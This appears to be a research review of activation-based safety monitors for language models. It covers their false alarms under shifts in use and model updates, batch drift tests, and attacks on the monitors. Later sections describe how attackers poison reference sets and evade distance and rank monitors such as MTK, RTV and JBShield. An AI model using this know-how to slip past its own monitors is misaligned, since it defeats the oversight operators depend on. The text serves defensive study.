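Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of harmful examples with harmless but unfamiliar ones, in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They used the monitored model's own activations at the last token of its reply, for six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. The reference set held about 206,000 safe examples. Some came from the same benchmarks as the harmful ones, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed just by recognising a text's source. The harmful cases were requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks.

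On the five larger models, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.893, so harmful cases tended to be further from the reference set than harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught between 41% and 64% of the harmful cases. A simple linear classifier with access to labelled harmful examples caught between 91% and 96%. The activations therefore contained much more information about harm than the distance captured.

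Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the reference set, everyday sentence completions and ordinary requests for help, to a test of their own distance detector. This detector had done about as well as Mahalanobis distance on the larger models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, sorts the safe examples into clusters, and measures how far a new case lies from the nearest cluster's centre on the features that are most often active. Across the six models, its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.94 before the new text was added and between 0.27 and 0.75 afterwards. On three models it fell below 0.5, which means that a randomly chosen harmless case was more likely to look suspicious than a randomly chosen harmful one.

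The harmful cases and the new harmless ones were both unusual, but they gathered in different clusters. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted the score separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the harmful cases and 1% of the new harmless ones. The AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. So the position of an activation could distinguish harm from novelty even where its distance could not, but the method needed labelled examples of both.

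Training a monitor on labelled examples does not guarantee that it responds to harm either. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues examined classifiers that learn to recognise malicious prompts from a model's activations. The classifiers did poorly on unfamiliar data, so the researchers suspected that the classifiers had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness, and found that they had.

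## What happens when ordinary use changes?

Chen and colleagues' detector failed when new kinds of harmless text arrived, and a popular service receives such text constantly. People write in another language, paste in whole documents, or give the assistant tasks its developers never considered. Developers also retrain or compress the model. Any of these changes can leave the reference set out of date.

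### What a 1% threshold promises

The promise of 1% false alarms depends on exchangeability, the assumption that a new harmless conversation and the ones that set the threshold could equally well have arrived in any order. If this holds, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n$ old scores and itself. With $S_{(k)}$ as the $k$-th highest of the old scores,

$$\Pr\big(S_{\text{new}} > S_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

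For the 2,160 benign conversations that Feng and colleagues used, and $k = 22$, the rate averaged over possible samples is 22/2,161, or 1.02%. The true rate for any one threshold will usually lie between about 0.6% and 1.4%.

The argument works for any scoring formula, but it collapses without exchangeability. If new conversations come from a different distribution, their scores may all lie above the threshold or all below it, so the false-positive rate can be anything from 0% to 100%. A larger sample of old conversations doesn't help, because it contains no information about the new ones. If a new type makes up a share $q$ of harmless traffic and the monitor flags a share $f$ of it, the overall false-positive rate is

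$$(1-q)\,\alpha + q f .$$

Recall can also change, and that is harder to notice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until somebody labels the live data, which may take days or weeks.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure $f$ for one new type, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They scored the translations using monitors with thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms on familiar conversations. Only the language had changed, so an ideal monitor would still flag about 1%. The table gives the results for the Gemma 9B guard model.

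| Monitor | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 492 of the 500, a higher share than for any kind of harmful conversation in the benchmark, familiar or not. Changing the language evidently moves the activations much further than lying about a tool does.

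Suppose Swahili conversations make up 5% of a service's harmless traffic. The overall false-positive rate is then

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 98.4\% \approx 5.9\%,$$

and after the update it is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 7.6\% \approx 1.3\%.$$

On a million harmless conversations a day, false alarms rise from 10,000 to about 58,700, then fall to about 13,300 after the update. If the same day brought 1,000 harmful conversations and the monitor caught 45% of them, the share of genuine alarms before the update would drop from 4.3% to 0.8%. Even a new type of conversation that made up 1% of traffic would nearly double false alarms.

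The operator could instead raise the threshold until the monitor again flagged 1% of harmless traffic. But at least four in five Swahili conversations would then score below the threshold, and the monitor would miss any harmful conversation with a similar score.

Adding 20 examples to a reference set of tens of thousands can change distances a lot because Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction. Suppose 40,000 safe conversations have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and every Swahili conversation lies 100 units away along it. With no Swahili examples in the reference set, this adds 10,000 to the squared distance of each Swahili conversation. When Swahili examples make up a share $p$ of the set, the variance in that direction becomes about $1 + 100^2 p$. With 20 examples, the variance is about 6, and the addition to the squared distance falls to about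 1,670. The addition stays below $1/p$, here about 2,000, however far away the new type lies.

The larger variance also makes the monitor less likely to flag anything else in that direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili. The benchmark has none, so the unchanged recall of 44.8% doesn't show whether the updated monitor would catch them. The guard model's perfect result is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may have correctly classified the conversations as safe, or it may flag nothing in Swahili.

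### Other languages and longer prompts

A detector trained on several languages can still work well in a new one. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) describes a detector that learns from labelled prompts in several languages to recognise jailbreaks in any language. When one language was left out of training, it caught between 83.3% and 100% of the jailbreaks in that language, and for most languages every prompt it flagged was a jailbreak. When three languages were left out at once, it still caught more than 97% of jailbreaks. Training on several languages, unlike using a reference set in one language, gives a detector a chance to learn which differences between prompts come from the language alone.

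*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) tests a nearest-neighbour monitor whose reference set contains 13,811 English attack prompts and no harmless ones. The monitor encodes each prompt with a separate multilingual encoder and flags it if it closely resembles a stored attack. The test prompts were in English and in Russian, Chinese and Arabic translation, and false positives were limited to 1%. On a collection of formulaic attacks, recall was 91.9% in English and between 78.5% and 87.7% in translation. On the most varied collection, it was 3.3% in English and between 4.5% and 6.4% in translation. Recall therefore depended far more on the kind of harm than on the language.

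Adding examples to a monitor that compares prompts with stored attacks can increase both recall and false alarms, because each new example can only increase a prompt's similarity to its nearest stored attack. When Alanova and colleagues increased the number of stored attacks from a quarter of the collection to all of it, recall on one English test rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, but the false-positive rate rose from 63.2% to 80.1%. Adding benign examples to a nearest-neighbour monitor has the opposite effect. Each addition can only shorten a prompt's distance to its nearest benign example, so at a fixed threshold false alarms and recall can both fall but never rise.

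The best evidence on very long prompts comes from trained classifiers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that take a model's activations as input) to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One type of probe, which averages over tokens with learned weights, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks in prompts that also contained large amounts of code and could run to about a million tokens. It raised no false alarms on harmless prompts of that length, so the number of alarms would not have revealed the missed attacks.

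Averaging scores over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. If all tokens count equally, a 90-token request makes up only one ten-thousandth of the average over a 900,000-token prompt. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. When Kramár and colleagues used the highest score for one probe, it missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

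A probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average worked better. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts. When trained on long prompts, the original probe missed 1.3% and flagged 1.2%, but this training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. A distance monitor that combines scores from many tokens faces the same trade-off. A monitor that uses only the last token avoids it, though a long prompt may still move that token's activations away from the reference set.

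Kramár and colleagues also tested harmless coding requests from a different Google service than the one that had supplied the training traffic. Each probe flagged less than 2% of these requests. A probe responds only to changes that affect its learned score, whereas a Mahalanobis monitor responds to a large change in any direction. This helps explain why new but harmless use is a bigger problem for Mahalanobis monitors.

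### When developers update the model

The network that produces the activations may change even if the inputs stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested this with linear probes trained on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The four kinds of probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that call for refusal. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the same models. Duan did not test distance monitors.

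Five of the twelve updates compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely. Three fine-tuned it for general instructions, safety or privacy using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of additional weights. Three more merged those weights into the model, and the last fine-tuned a compressed model for safety. Across layers and repeated training runs, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

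| Update | Median fall in AUROC | Fall of 0.05 or more | Final AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.002 to 0.006 | 1.9% of cases | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, separate weights | 0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning, merged weights | 0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning a compressed model | 0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Compression is meant to preserve the model's behaviour and seems to leave its activations mostly unchanged, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. Fine-tuning affected personal-information probes most, with large falls in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Even modest falls in AUROC could matter in practice. The harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

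The updated activations still contained most of the information the probe needed. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probe on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. Engineers run the same prompts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method worked in all of them. The standard was fairly lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, but the detailed results were better than the standard required. Personal-information probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 originally.

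Developers may not have time to test every monitor after every update, so Duan trained a model to predict which monitors would deteriorate. The model used only information available beforehand, such as the type of update, the monitor's original accuracy and the geometry of the activations. For types of update absent from its training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual deterioration, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of past averages. For a new language model, the advantage was small, 0.67 against 0.64. Engineers can use the predictions to decide which monitors to test first, but monitors with a low predicted risk still need testing.

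Distance monitors could be more fragile than these probes. If fine-tuning shifted every coordinate by half a standard deviation for all inputs in the earlier example with 4,096 independent coordinates, a linear probe's scores would all change by the same amount. Its AUROC would stay the same, and a new threshold would correct for the shift. For a Mahalanobis monitor with the old reference set, the average squared distance of harmless inputs would rise from 4,096 to 5,120. The threshold for 1% false alarms was about 4,310, so the monitor would flag nearly every input.

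These monitors are also easier to rebuild. If engineers have kept the reference texts, not just the activations, they can run the texts through the updated model and recompute the mean, covariance and threshold without any harmful examples. Mapping new activations back to old ones is riskier for these monitors than for a probe. If engineers fit the map by least squares, the mapped activations will vary less than the originals, which makes their distances too small and the monitor too lenient.

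### Testing a whole batch

To check whether use has changed, an operator can compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch, since one strange conversation isn't enough evidence. A two-sample test assesses whether both batches could plausibly come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (2018) studied such tests for machine learning systems, aiming to detect a change from as few examples as possible and to find the examples responsible for it.

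A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which looks only at the monitor's scores. Let $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $s$, and $\hat F_{\text{new}}(s)$ the same share for recent inputs. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \sup_s \big|\hat F_{\text{new}}(s) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big| .$$

If 90% of reference scores but only 60% of recent scores are below some value, $D$ is at least 0.3. This test can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, uses the activations directly and measures whether recent ones resemble one another more than they resemble the reference set.

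Leong applied the KS test to the outputs of four safety classifiers, comparing the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. In 800 simulated runs, the inputs changed partway through to paraphrased, code-switched or otherwise altered prompts. In 86.8% of runs, the test raised an alarm after the change and no alarm on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 40 inputs after the change. But most of the new inputs were harmful and the reference inputs were not, so the change was much larger than a shift between two kinds of harmless use.

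The same test also flagged harmless variety. Its false alarms rose 5.4-fold on a mixture of real traffic unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. A batch test therefore needs a current reference set, just as the monitor does. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. A hundred independent tests, each with a 1% false alarm rate, have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so the threshold must depend on how long the test will run.

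Batch tests are good at noticing large changes but poor at noticing rare ones. Suppose a share $q$ of a batch of $n$ inputs comes from a new type whose average score is $\delta$ standard deviations higher. The batch average is then higher by about

$$q\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}$$

of its own standard errors. With $\delta = 3$, an operator who waits for a rise of three standard errors needs about 400 inputs if the new type makes up 5% of traffic, but a million if it makes up 0.1%.

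Even a correct alarm shows only that traffic has changed. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) notes that ordinary tests flag minor, harmless differences, and proposes testing whether the new sample contains substantially more outliers than the reference sample. This would prevent some unnecessary alarms, but not those caused by the Swahili conversations, which are nearly all outliers even though they are harmless.

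*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a test for finding what has changed. The test compares a model's activations (its hidden states) across a whole batch of prompts with those in an attack-free reference set. It adapts to the data and returns an overall anomaly score and the features that separate the two batches. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

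The features also showed two groups of jailbreaks, direct requests and requests with an elaborate set-up, which differed from ordinary traffic in nearly perpendicular directions. The same two directions appeared in benign data. An operator who can see which features have changed is more likely to tell a wave of attacks from a new group of customers. But a new harmless use would also make the batch differ from the reference set, so someone still has to interpret the features and read some of the prompts.

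### Who decides what counts as normal

The Swahili test supports only part of the remedy that Feng and colleagues propose for false alarms. Adding 20 examples is easy, but verifying that they are harmless takes more work. The experiment did not test that step, because the researchers had translated conversations they already knew to be safe.

In the example with a million conversations a day, the operator would face about 49,000 alarms from Swahili conversations, mixed with nearly 10,000 others. Someone has to notice the pattern, find a reviewer who reads Swahili or trust a machine translation, and decide which conversations are harmless. If the reviewer reads 20 at random and finds nothing harmful, up to 14% of the rest could still be harmful, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would mean reading about 300 and still finding nothing harmful. A language model could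 do the reading, but it might miss the same conversations as other automatic checks, and the distance monitor is there to catch those.

A monitor that added every input it accepted to its reference set, without review, would adapt slowly where adaptation matters most. It would reject 98.4% of the Swahili conversations and so learn from very few of them. It would also add any harmful inputs that it had failed to flag, and over time these could shift the reference set until the monitor accepted inputs that it would once have flagged.

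Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast this can happen for a simple monitor that flags anything more than a fixed radius from the mean of its reference set. An accepted input lies at most one radius from the current mean, so adding it to $m-1$ others moves the mean by at most $1/m$ of a radius. If the monitor starts with $n$ examples and keeps all its data, each addition counts for less than the one before, and after $i$ additions the total displacement in radii is

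$$D_i \le \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

If the monitor drops an old example for every new one, the reference set stays at $n$ examples and each addition keeps its full effect. The displacement can then reach

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

| Unverified additions, as a multiple of the original set | Largest displacement, all data kept | Largest displacement, old data dropped |
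|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 radii | 1 radius |
| 5 | 1.79 radii | 5 radii |
| 10 | 2.40 radii | 10 radii |

Moving the mean by three radii requires adding 19 times as many examples as the original set contained if the monitor keeps all its data, but only three times as many if it drops old data. Keeping everything is therefore much safer against contamination, but it slows legitimate adaptation just as much, because the same formula applies to harmful inputs and to a new customer's inputs.

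These figures assume that all the additions come from someone trying to move the mean. If such inputs are only a share $\nu$ of traffic, and the rest stays centred on the original mean, ordinary inputs keep pulling the mean back. Kloft and Laskov show that the expected displacement never exceeds

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

however long the process continues. This is 0.05 radii for a share of 5% and 0.25 radii for a share of 20%. For 20 kinds of attack on a web server, they calculated that an attacker would need between about 5% and 15% of the traffic. They simulated one case, with a predicted requirement of 15.2%, and the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. A busy public service makes such a share expensive, but the operator of a small internal tool can't count on that.

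Another recommendation is to collect new data for a while before using it to update the monitor, and to switch off updates if the false-positive rate exceeds a limit. This works well when ordinary use is stable. But a change in ordinary use also raises the false-positive rate, so the rule stops updates just when the monitor needs them, and a person has to decide whether to update it.

The bounds apply to a monitor that uses only the mean. A Mahalanobis monitor also uses the variance, and the Swahili test shows how much a few examples from a new direction can change it. A monitor that adds only inputs it has accepted would seldom add examples that far away, but this protection fails if a reviewer approves a bad batch by mistake. With a nearest-neighbour monitor, $k$ similar attacks mislabelled as benign are enough to let others like them through. If $k = 50$ and there are 40,000 accepted conversations,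 the same 50 attacks would move the mean by at most about a thousandth of a radius.

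## Can attackers keep activations close to the known examples?

An attacker who cannot add examples to the reference set can still look for harmful inputs whose activations lie close to it. On image networks, attackers have easily found inputs that evade distance monitors. Two monitors built for language models in 2026 were much harder to evade, but only in small tests run by their designers.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality in 2018

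Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point, at first seemed to detect altered images very well. Against the most effective attack that Ma and colleagues tried, their detector had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.992 on three image collections, compared with 0.907 to 0.954 for a combination of two older measures. When they trained the detector only on the simplest attack, its AUROC on four other attacks was still between 0.82 and 0.93.

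Ma and colleagues also designed an attack on their own LID detector. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of pictures when the detector used a single layer, and on all of them when it used every layer. They concluded that an attacker gained no advantage by taking the LID score into account, but they mainly wanted to understand altered pictures and did not present LID as a complete defence.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker could evade the LID detector while ignoring its score. The pictures in the original tests had fooled the network only by a narrow margin, whereas theirs were misclassified with high confidence. The network's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector flagged 3% of these pictures and 2% of unaltered ones.

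A plausible explanation is that a narrowly misclassified picture lies between the regions of two classes, so its neighbours come from several surfaces and its LID is high. A confidently misclassified picture may lie well inside the wrong class's region, where its neighbours are arranged normally.

Training the detector on high-confidence pictures doesn't solve the problem. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, trained a separate detector for each attack and confidence level, then tested it on pictures of the same kind. On small colour photographs, these detectors caught 89% of one attack's low-confidence pictures but only 40% of its most confident ones, and 43% of another attack's low-confidence pictures. A single detector trained on five confidence levels caught less than 45% at every level.

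Lu and colleagues also tested transferred pictures, which an attacker makes using a different network from the one under attack. On handwritten digits, the detector caught 31% of the most confident pictures from one attack, and 68% both fooled the target network and escaped detection. On colour photographs, the detector caught only 23%, but only about 19% both fooled the target network and escaped detection, because most of the pictures did not fool that network.

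### Why a failed attack proves little

An automated attack usually improves an input in small steps, guided by how the score changes. LID changes erratically because different examples become the nearest neighbours as the input moves. A step that improves the score for the current neighbours may worsen it for the next ones. Athalye and colleagues think this is why Ma and colleagues' own attack failed. The failure was a warning sign because the attack could alter a picture without limit. In principle, it could have turned the picture into an ordinary picture of something else, so a working search should nearly always have succeeded.

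A monitor is secure only if attackers can't find harmful inputs with low scores by any method. Suppose a monitor randomly gives half of all harmful inputs a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. A search that changes an input in small steps gets no guidance, because an input's score doesn't help predict the scores of similar inputs. But an attacker who tries unrelated harmful inputs needs only two attempts on average to find one that scores 0.

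Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, including LID, from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven owed their apparent strength to obstacles of this kind, and the researchers got past six of those completely and one partially. They add that a defence is not more robust just because an attack on it takes longer, such as ten seconds instead of one.

### Mahalanobis distance against an informed attacker

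Mahalanobis distance doesn't present even this obstacle, because it changes smoothly as an activation moves. Borji tested it on pictures altered so heavily that people no longer recognise them, although the network still gives the original label with near-total confidence. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on the originals to 8% on the most heavily altered pictures.

These pictures are a good test for a distance monitor because the output looks normal and only the input is strange. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of them. A Mahalanobis detector with a 5% false-positive rate on small colour photographs flagged all of these pictures, but only 70% of pictures of house numbers, which really were unlike the training data.

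When the attacker took the detector into account, detection fell from 100% to 0%. The attacker altered the pictures as heavily as before, and the network still gave at least 99% of them their original label, so the attacker gave up almost nothing to evade detection. A second detector, which Borji fitted on separate pictures, also caught none, so keeping the reference set secret would not have helped. Training the network to resist small alterations didn't help either.

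Access to the network probably matters more. On larger photographs, a second network kept the original label for only 10% of the pictures made for the first network, and for almost none of the most heavily altered ones. This suggests that an attacker without the right network would struggle even to get the intended output, although the test did not involve evading a detector.

Even against oblivious attackers, who ignore the detector, detection depended on the network and the distance formula. On a small vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance caught only 43% to 50% of the altered pictures. A nearest-neighbour detector with cosine distance caught none of them. This may be because the altered pictures' activations had an abnormal length but a normal direction, and cosine distance ignores length.

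One detector, which used a separate covariance matrix for each class, caught none of the adaptive attacks once its threshold was corrected. It had seemed to resist them because its original threshold was set on the same pictures as its means and covariances. That threshold flagged 77% of new, unaltered pictures instead of the intended 5%, so it flagged many attacks too.

The statistics of fitting explain how a threshold can go so wrong. If engineers fit a mean and covariance to $n$ examples with $d$ dimensions, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of those same examples is exactly $d$. For new examples from the same Gaussian, it is

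$$\frac{(n+1)\,d}{n-d-2}.$$

If the mean and covariance are estimated from 1,000 known examples in 512 dimensions, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is 512 for those examples and about 1,055 for new harmless inputs. A threshold that only 5% of the known examples exceed would therefore flag nearly all new harmless inputs.

Attackers have also evaded Mahalanobis monitors that use language models' raw activations, as Derya and Sunar note in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). Two recent monitors are designed to make evasion harder by changing what they measure.

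### Neighbour ranks across layers

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MTK, a monitor that uses ranks instead of distances. Its reference bank contains 800 benign prompts and 800 plainly harmful requests, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer of the monitored model, MTK sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt's last-token activation, then averages the list positions of the ten nearest benign references.

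If the ten nearest references are all benign, they hold positions 1 to 10 and their average position is 5.5. If twenty harmful requests lie closer than any benign prompt, the ten nearest benign prompts hold positions 21 to 30 and their average is 25.5. A model with 32 layers gives a list of 32 numbers, one average per layer. An isolation forest trained only on benign prompts then scores how unusual the list is. It splits the data at random points and counts the splits needed to separate one case from the rest, because unusual cases take fewer splits.

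MTK is based on the idea that a jailbreak combines a harmful request with text that gets the model to answer it. Its activations lie near those of plain harmful requests in some layers and near those of benign prompts in others, so its ranks rise and fall across layers in an unusual pattern. Ranks don't change if all distances double, which protects the monitor from some shifts. But a prompt far from the whole bank still gets a normal rank if it is slightly closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones. Much like kNNGuard, MTK therefore measures how closely a prompt resembles known harmful examples more than how unusual it is.

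MTK's average AUROC on ten types of ordinary jailbreak was between 0.92 and 0.95 for each of four models. It had the highest AUROC of eight detectors in 31 of 40 combinations of model and jailbreak. Its results varied with its settings, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as insensitive to them. The AUROC on Llama 2 ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 with different sources for the bank. A bank with 800 examples of each kind averaged 0.938 on three types of jailbreak, while one with 1,600 of each averaged 0.906. More data should not make a monitor worse, so the choice of 800 may have suited these tests.

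For the adaptive tests, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model and the monitor. They first attacked four other detectors, each with an attack designed for it, and recall fell to between 0% and 28%. MTK caught 76% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 85% of those on Vicuna, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. Not all the attacks produced a harmful reply, so the researchers also estimated how often an attack both worked and escaped detection:

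$$\text{joint success} = \text{jailbreak success} \times (1-\text{recall}).$$

For Llama 2 this is 0.72 × 0.24, or 17%, and for Vicuna it is 0.88 × 0.15, or 13%. The four other detectors averaged 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna.

Multiplying the rates is correct if recall covers only successful jailbreaks, or if success and evasion are independent. If recall covers all attempts, the true figure for Llama 2 could be as high as 24% if successful attempts also tend to evade the monitor, or close to zero if attempts that evade it usually fail to jailbreak the model.

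The sample also seems to be small. Zhang and colleagues describe test sets with 500 attacks, but their results for the adaptive attack on Llama 2 appear to come from only 21 cases. They published recall for 27 variants of this attack, and 16 of the 19 values below 100% match a whole number of cases out of 21. The 76% figure is probably 16 out of 21, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 89%.

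An attacker can't easily search for inputs with good ranks because ranks change in jumps, which Zhang and colleagues consider an advantage of MTK. LID had the same advantage in 2018. The adaptive attacks therefore used smoother substitutes for the ranks. In the family that the researchers considered strongest, putting more weight on evasion did not steadily lower recall. This could mean that MTK is robust, or equally that the substitutes did not guide the search well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks might keep a jailbreak's activations among the benign ones throughout the network.

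### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary benign prompts, MTK flagged 2% of these and caught 95% of ordinary jailbreaks. Seven other detectors flagged between 3% and 55% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

MTK's advantage is less impressive than it looks because 200 of its 800 benign references came from the same benchmark as the test prompts. When the researchers added some prompts of this kind to the other detectors' training data, false alarms fell, but recall usually fell too, in one case from 73% to 41%. Better data therefore doesn't fully explain MTK's advantage. But without a test of MTK that leaves these references out, we can't tell how it would treat an unfamiliar group of alarming but harmless prompts.

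The test also left out every prompt that the monitored model had refused to answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector based on the model's activations can't recognise such a prompt as harmless when the model treats it as harmful. That may be true, but excluding these prompts removes the cases most likely to cause false alarms, so the 2% figure applies only to prompts that the model already handled correctly.

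### Fifteen features related to refusal

Derya and Sunar first attacked JBShield, a monitor that flags a prompt only if two signals are both high. Up to 53% of the prompts their attack generated got past the monitor and produced a harmful reply, although JBShield's designers had reported that adaptive attacks never succeeded. Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV).

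RTV relies on the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activation on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. Earlier research on 13 chat models had found that adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, while removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. RTV measures the cosine of the angle between the activation and this direction at three layers and for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of these numbers from harmless prompts and from plainly harmful ones, and takes the smaller:

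$$M(x) = \min\{D_{\text{harmless}}(x),\, D_{\text{harmful}}(x)\}.$$

A plainly harmful request therefore gets a low score, on the assumption that the model will refuse it without help. RTV flags prompts that resemble neither group. A prompt at a distance of 7 from the harmless prompts and 8 from the harmful ones gets a score of 7, well above the median of 2.7 for both groups.

RTV uses only 15 features, so its covariance matrix has 120 distinct entries instead of millions, and 100 prompts of each kind are enough to estimate it. RTV sets its threshold on the same prompts it uses to estimate its means and covariances, as Borji's misleading detector did, but the distortion is much smaller. By the formula above, new prompts would have an average squared distance of about 18 instead of 15, so the true false-positive rate may be somewhat higher than the intended 5%.

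RTV flagged all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had designed to evade JBShield. Those prompts targeted a different monitor, so RTV was also tested against two adaptive attacks with full access to the model and to RTV itself. These attacks succeeded on 4% and 7% of 100 prompts. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure is wide, from about 3% to 14%.

These low figures are in serious doubt because the printed formula for the adaptive attacks appears to contain an error that would work against evasion. The results stand if this is only a misprint, but if the experiments used the formula as printed, RTV has not yet been tested against a real attempt at evasion.

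RTV also missed many jailbreaks whose makers knew nothing about it. In a test with 50 prompts from each of nine standard types, it caught all the prompts of five types and 96%, 88% and 72% of three others. It caught 58% of the remaining type, fluent natural-language prompts written with the help of a language model. Derya and Sunar explain that the features of these prompts lie close to those of harmless ones, which they consider a basic problem for any monitor that uses activations. MTK's results suggest that the problem may be less general, since MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same jailbreak type and model.

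### Must a jailbreak look different?

Derya and Sunar argue that RTV is hard to evade because the attacker's two aims conflict. To get an answer, the attacker has to suppress the model's refusal, which changes the refusal features. But the attacker also has to give these features the values they have on harmless prompts, or the monitor will catch the attack. If the attacker can't do both at once, the monitor will always be able to detect harmful compliance.

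The problem with this argument is that models also comply with harmless prompts. The harmless values of the refusal features are, by definition, values at which the model answers. An attacker who moved a harmful request's features all the way to those values would probably both get an answer and evade the monitor. Derya and Sunar's first attack left its prompts in a sparsely populated zone between the harmful and harmless groups, which is why RTV caught them. This shows that a model can start to comply before its features look harmless, but it doesn't rule out an attacker pushing them further.

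Derya and Sunar point out that, across 200 attempts, every prompt that evaded RTV also got the model to answer. They take this to mean that evading the monitor is harder than getting an answer. But if the two aims strongly conflicted, we would expect some prompts to evade the monitor without getting an answer. There were apparently only about 11 successful evasions, which is too few to settle the matter. The model answered in about 95% of all attempts, so if evasion and compliance were unrelated, the chance of getting an answer in all 11 would be $0.95^{11}$, or 57%.

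The fluent jailbreaks are stronger evidence against a general conflict. RTV missed 42% of them, so those prompts had refusal features within the normal range for harmless or plainly harmful requests. Derya and Sunar suggest that the adaptive attacks succeeded on requests that were naturally closer to the harmless group. Any conflict therefore depends on the request and its wording.

The claim is easier to defend if it is about harmful content instead of refusal, because a model's activations must differ somewhere when it writes harmful instructions. MTK and RTV check only the prompt. A monitor that checked the reply might leave attackers less freedom, provided that nobody had trained the model to keep its activations normal while misbehaving. But the monitor would have to measure the right features, and the experiments with MTK and RTV don't test this idea.

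### What evasion costs

Derya and Sunar measure an attacker's effort by the number of steps in the search. The stronger attack on RTV took 13 times as many steps per prompt as the attack on JBShield and succeeded about an eighth as often, so each success took roughly 100 times as many steps. This would substantially deter someone who needed many different attacks, but it matters less to someone who needs only one, because a prompt that works can be reused.

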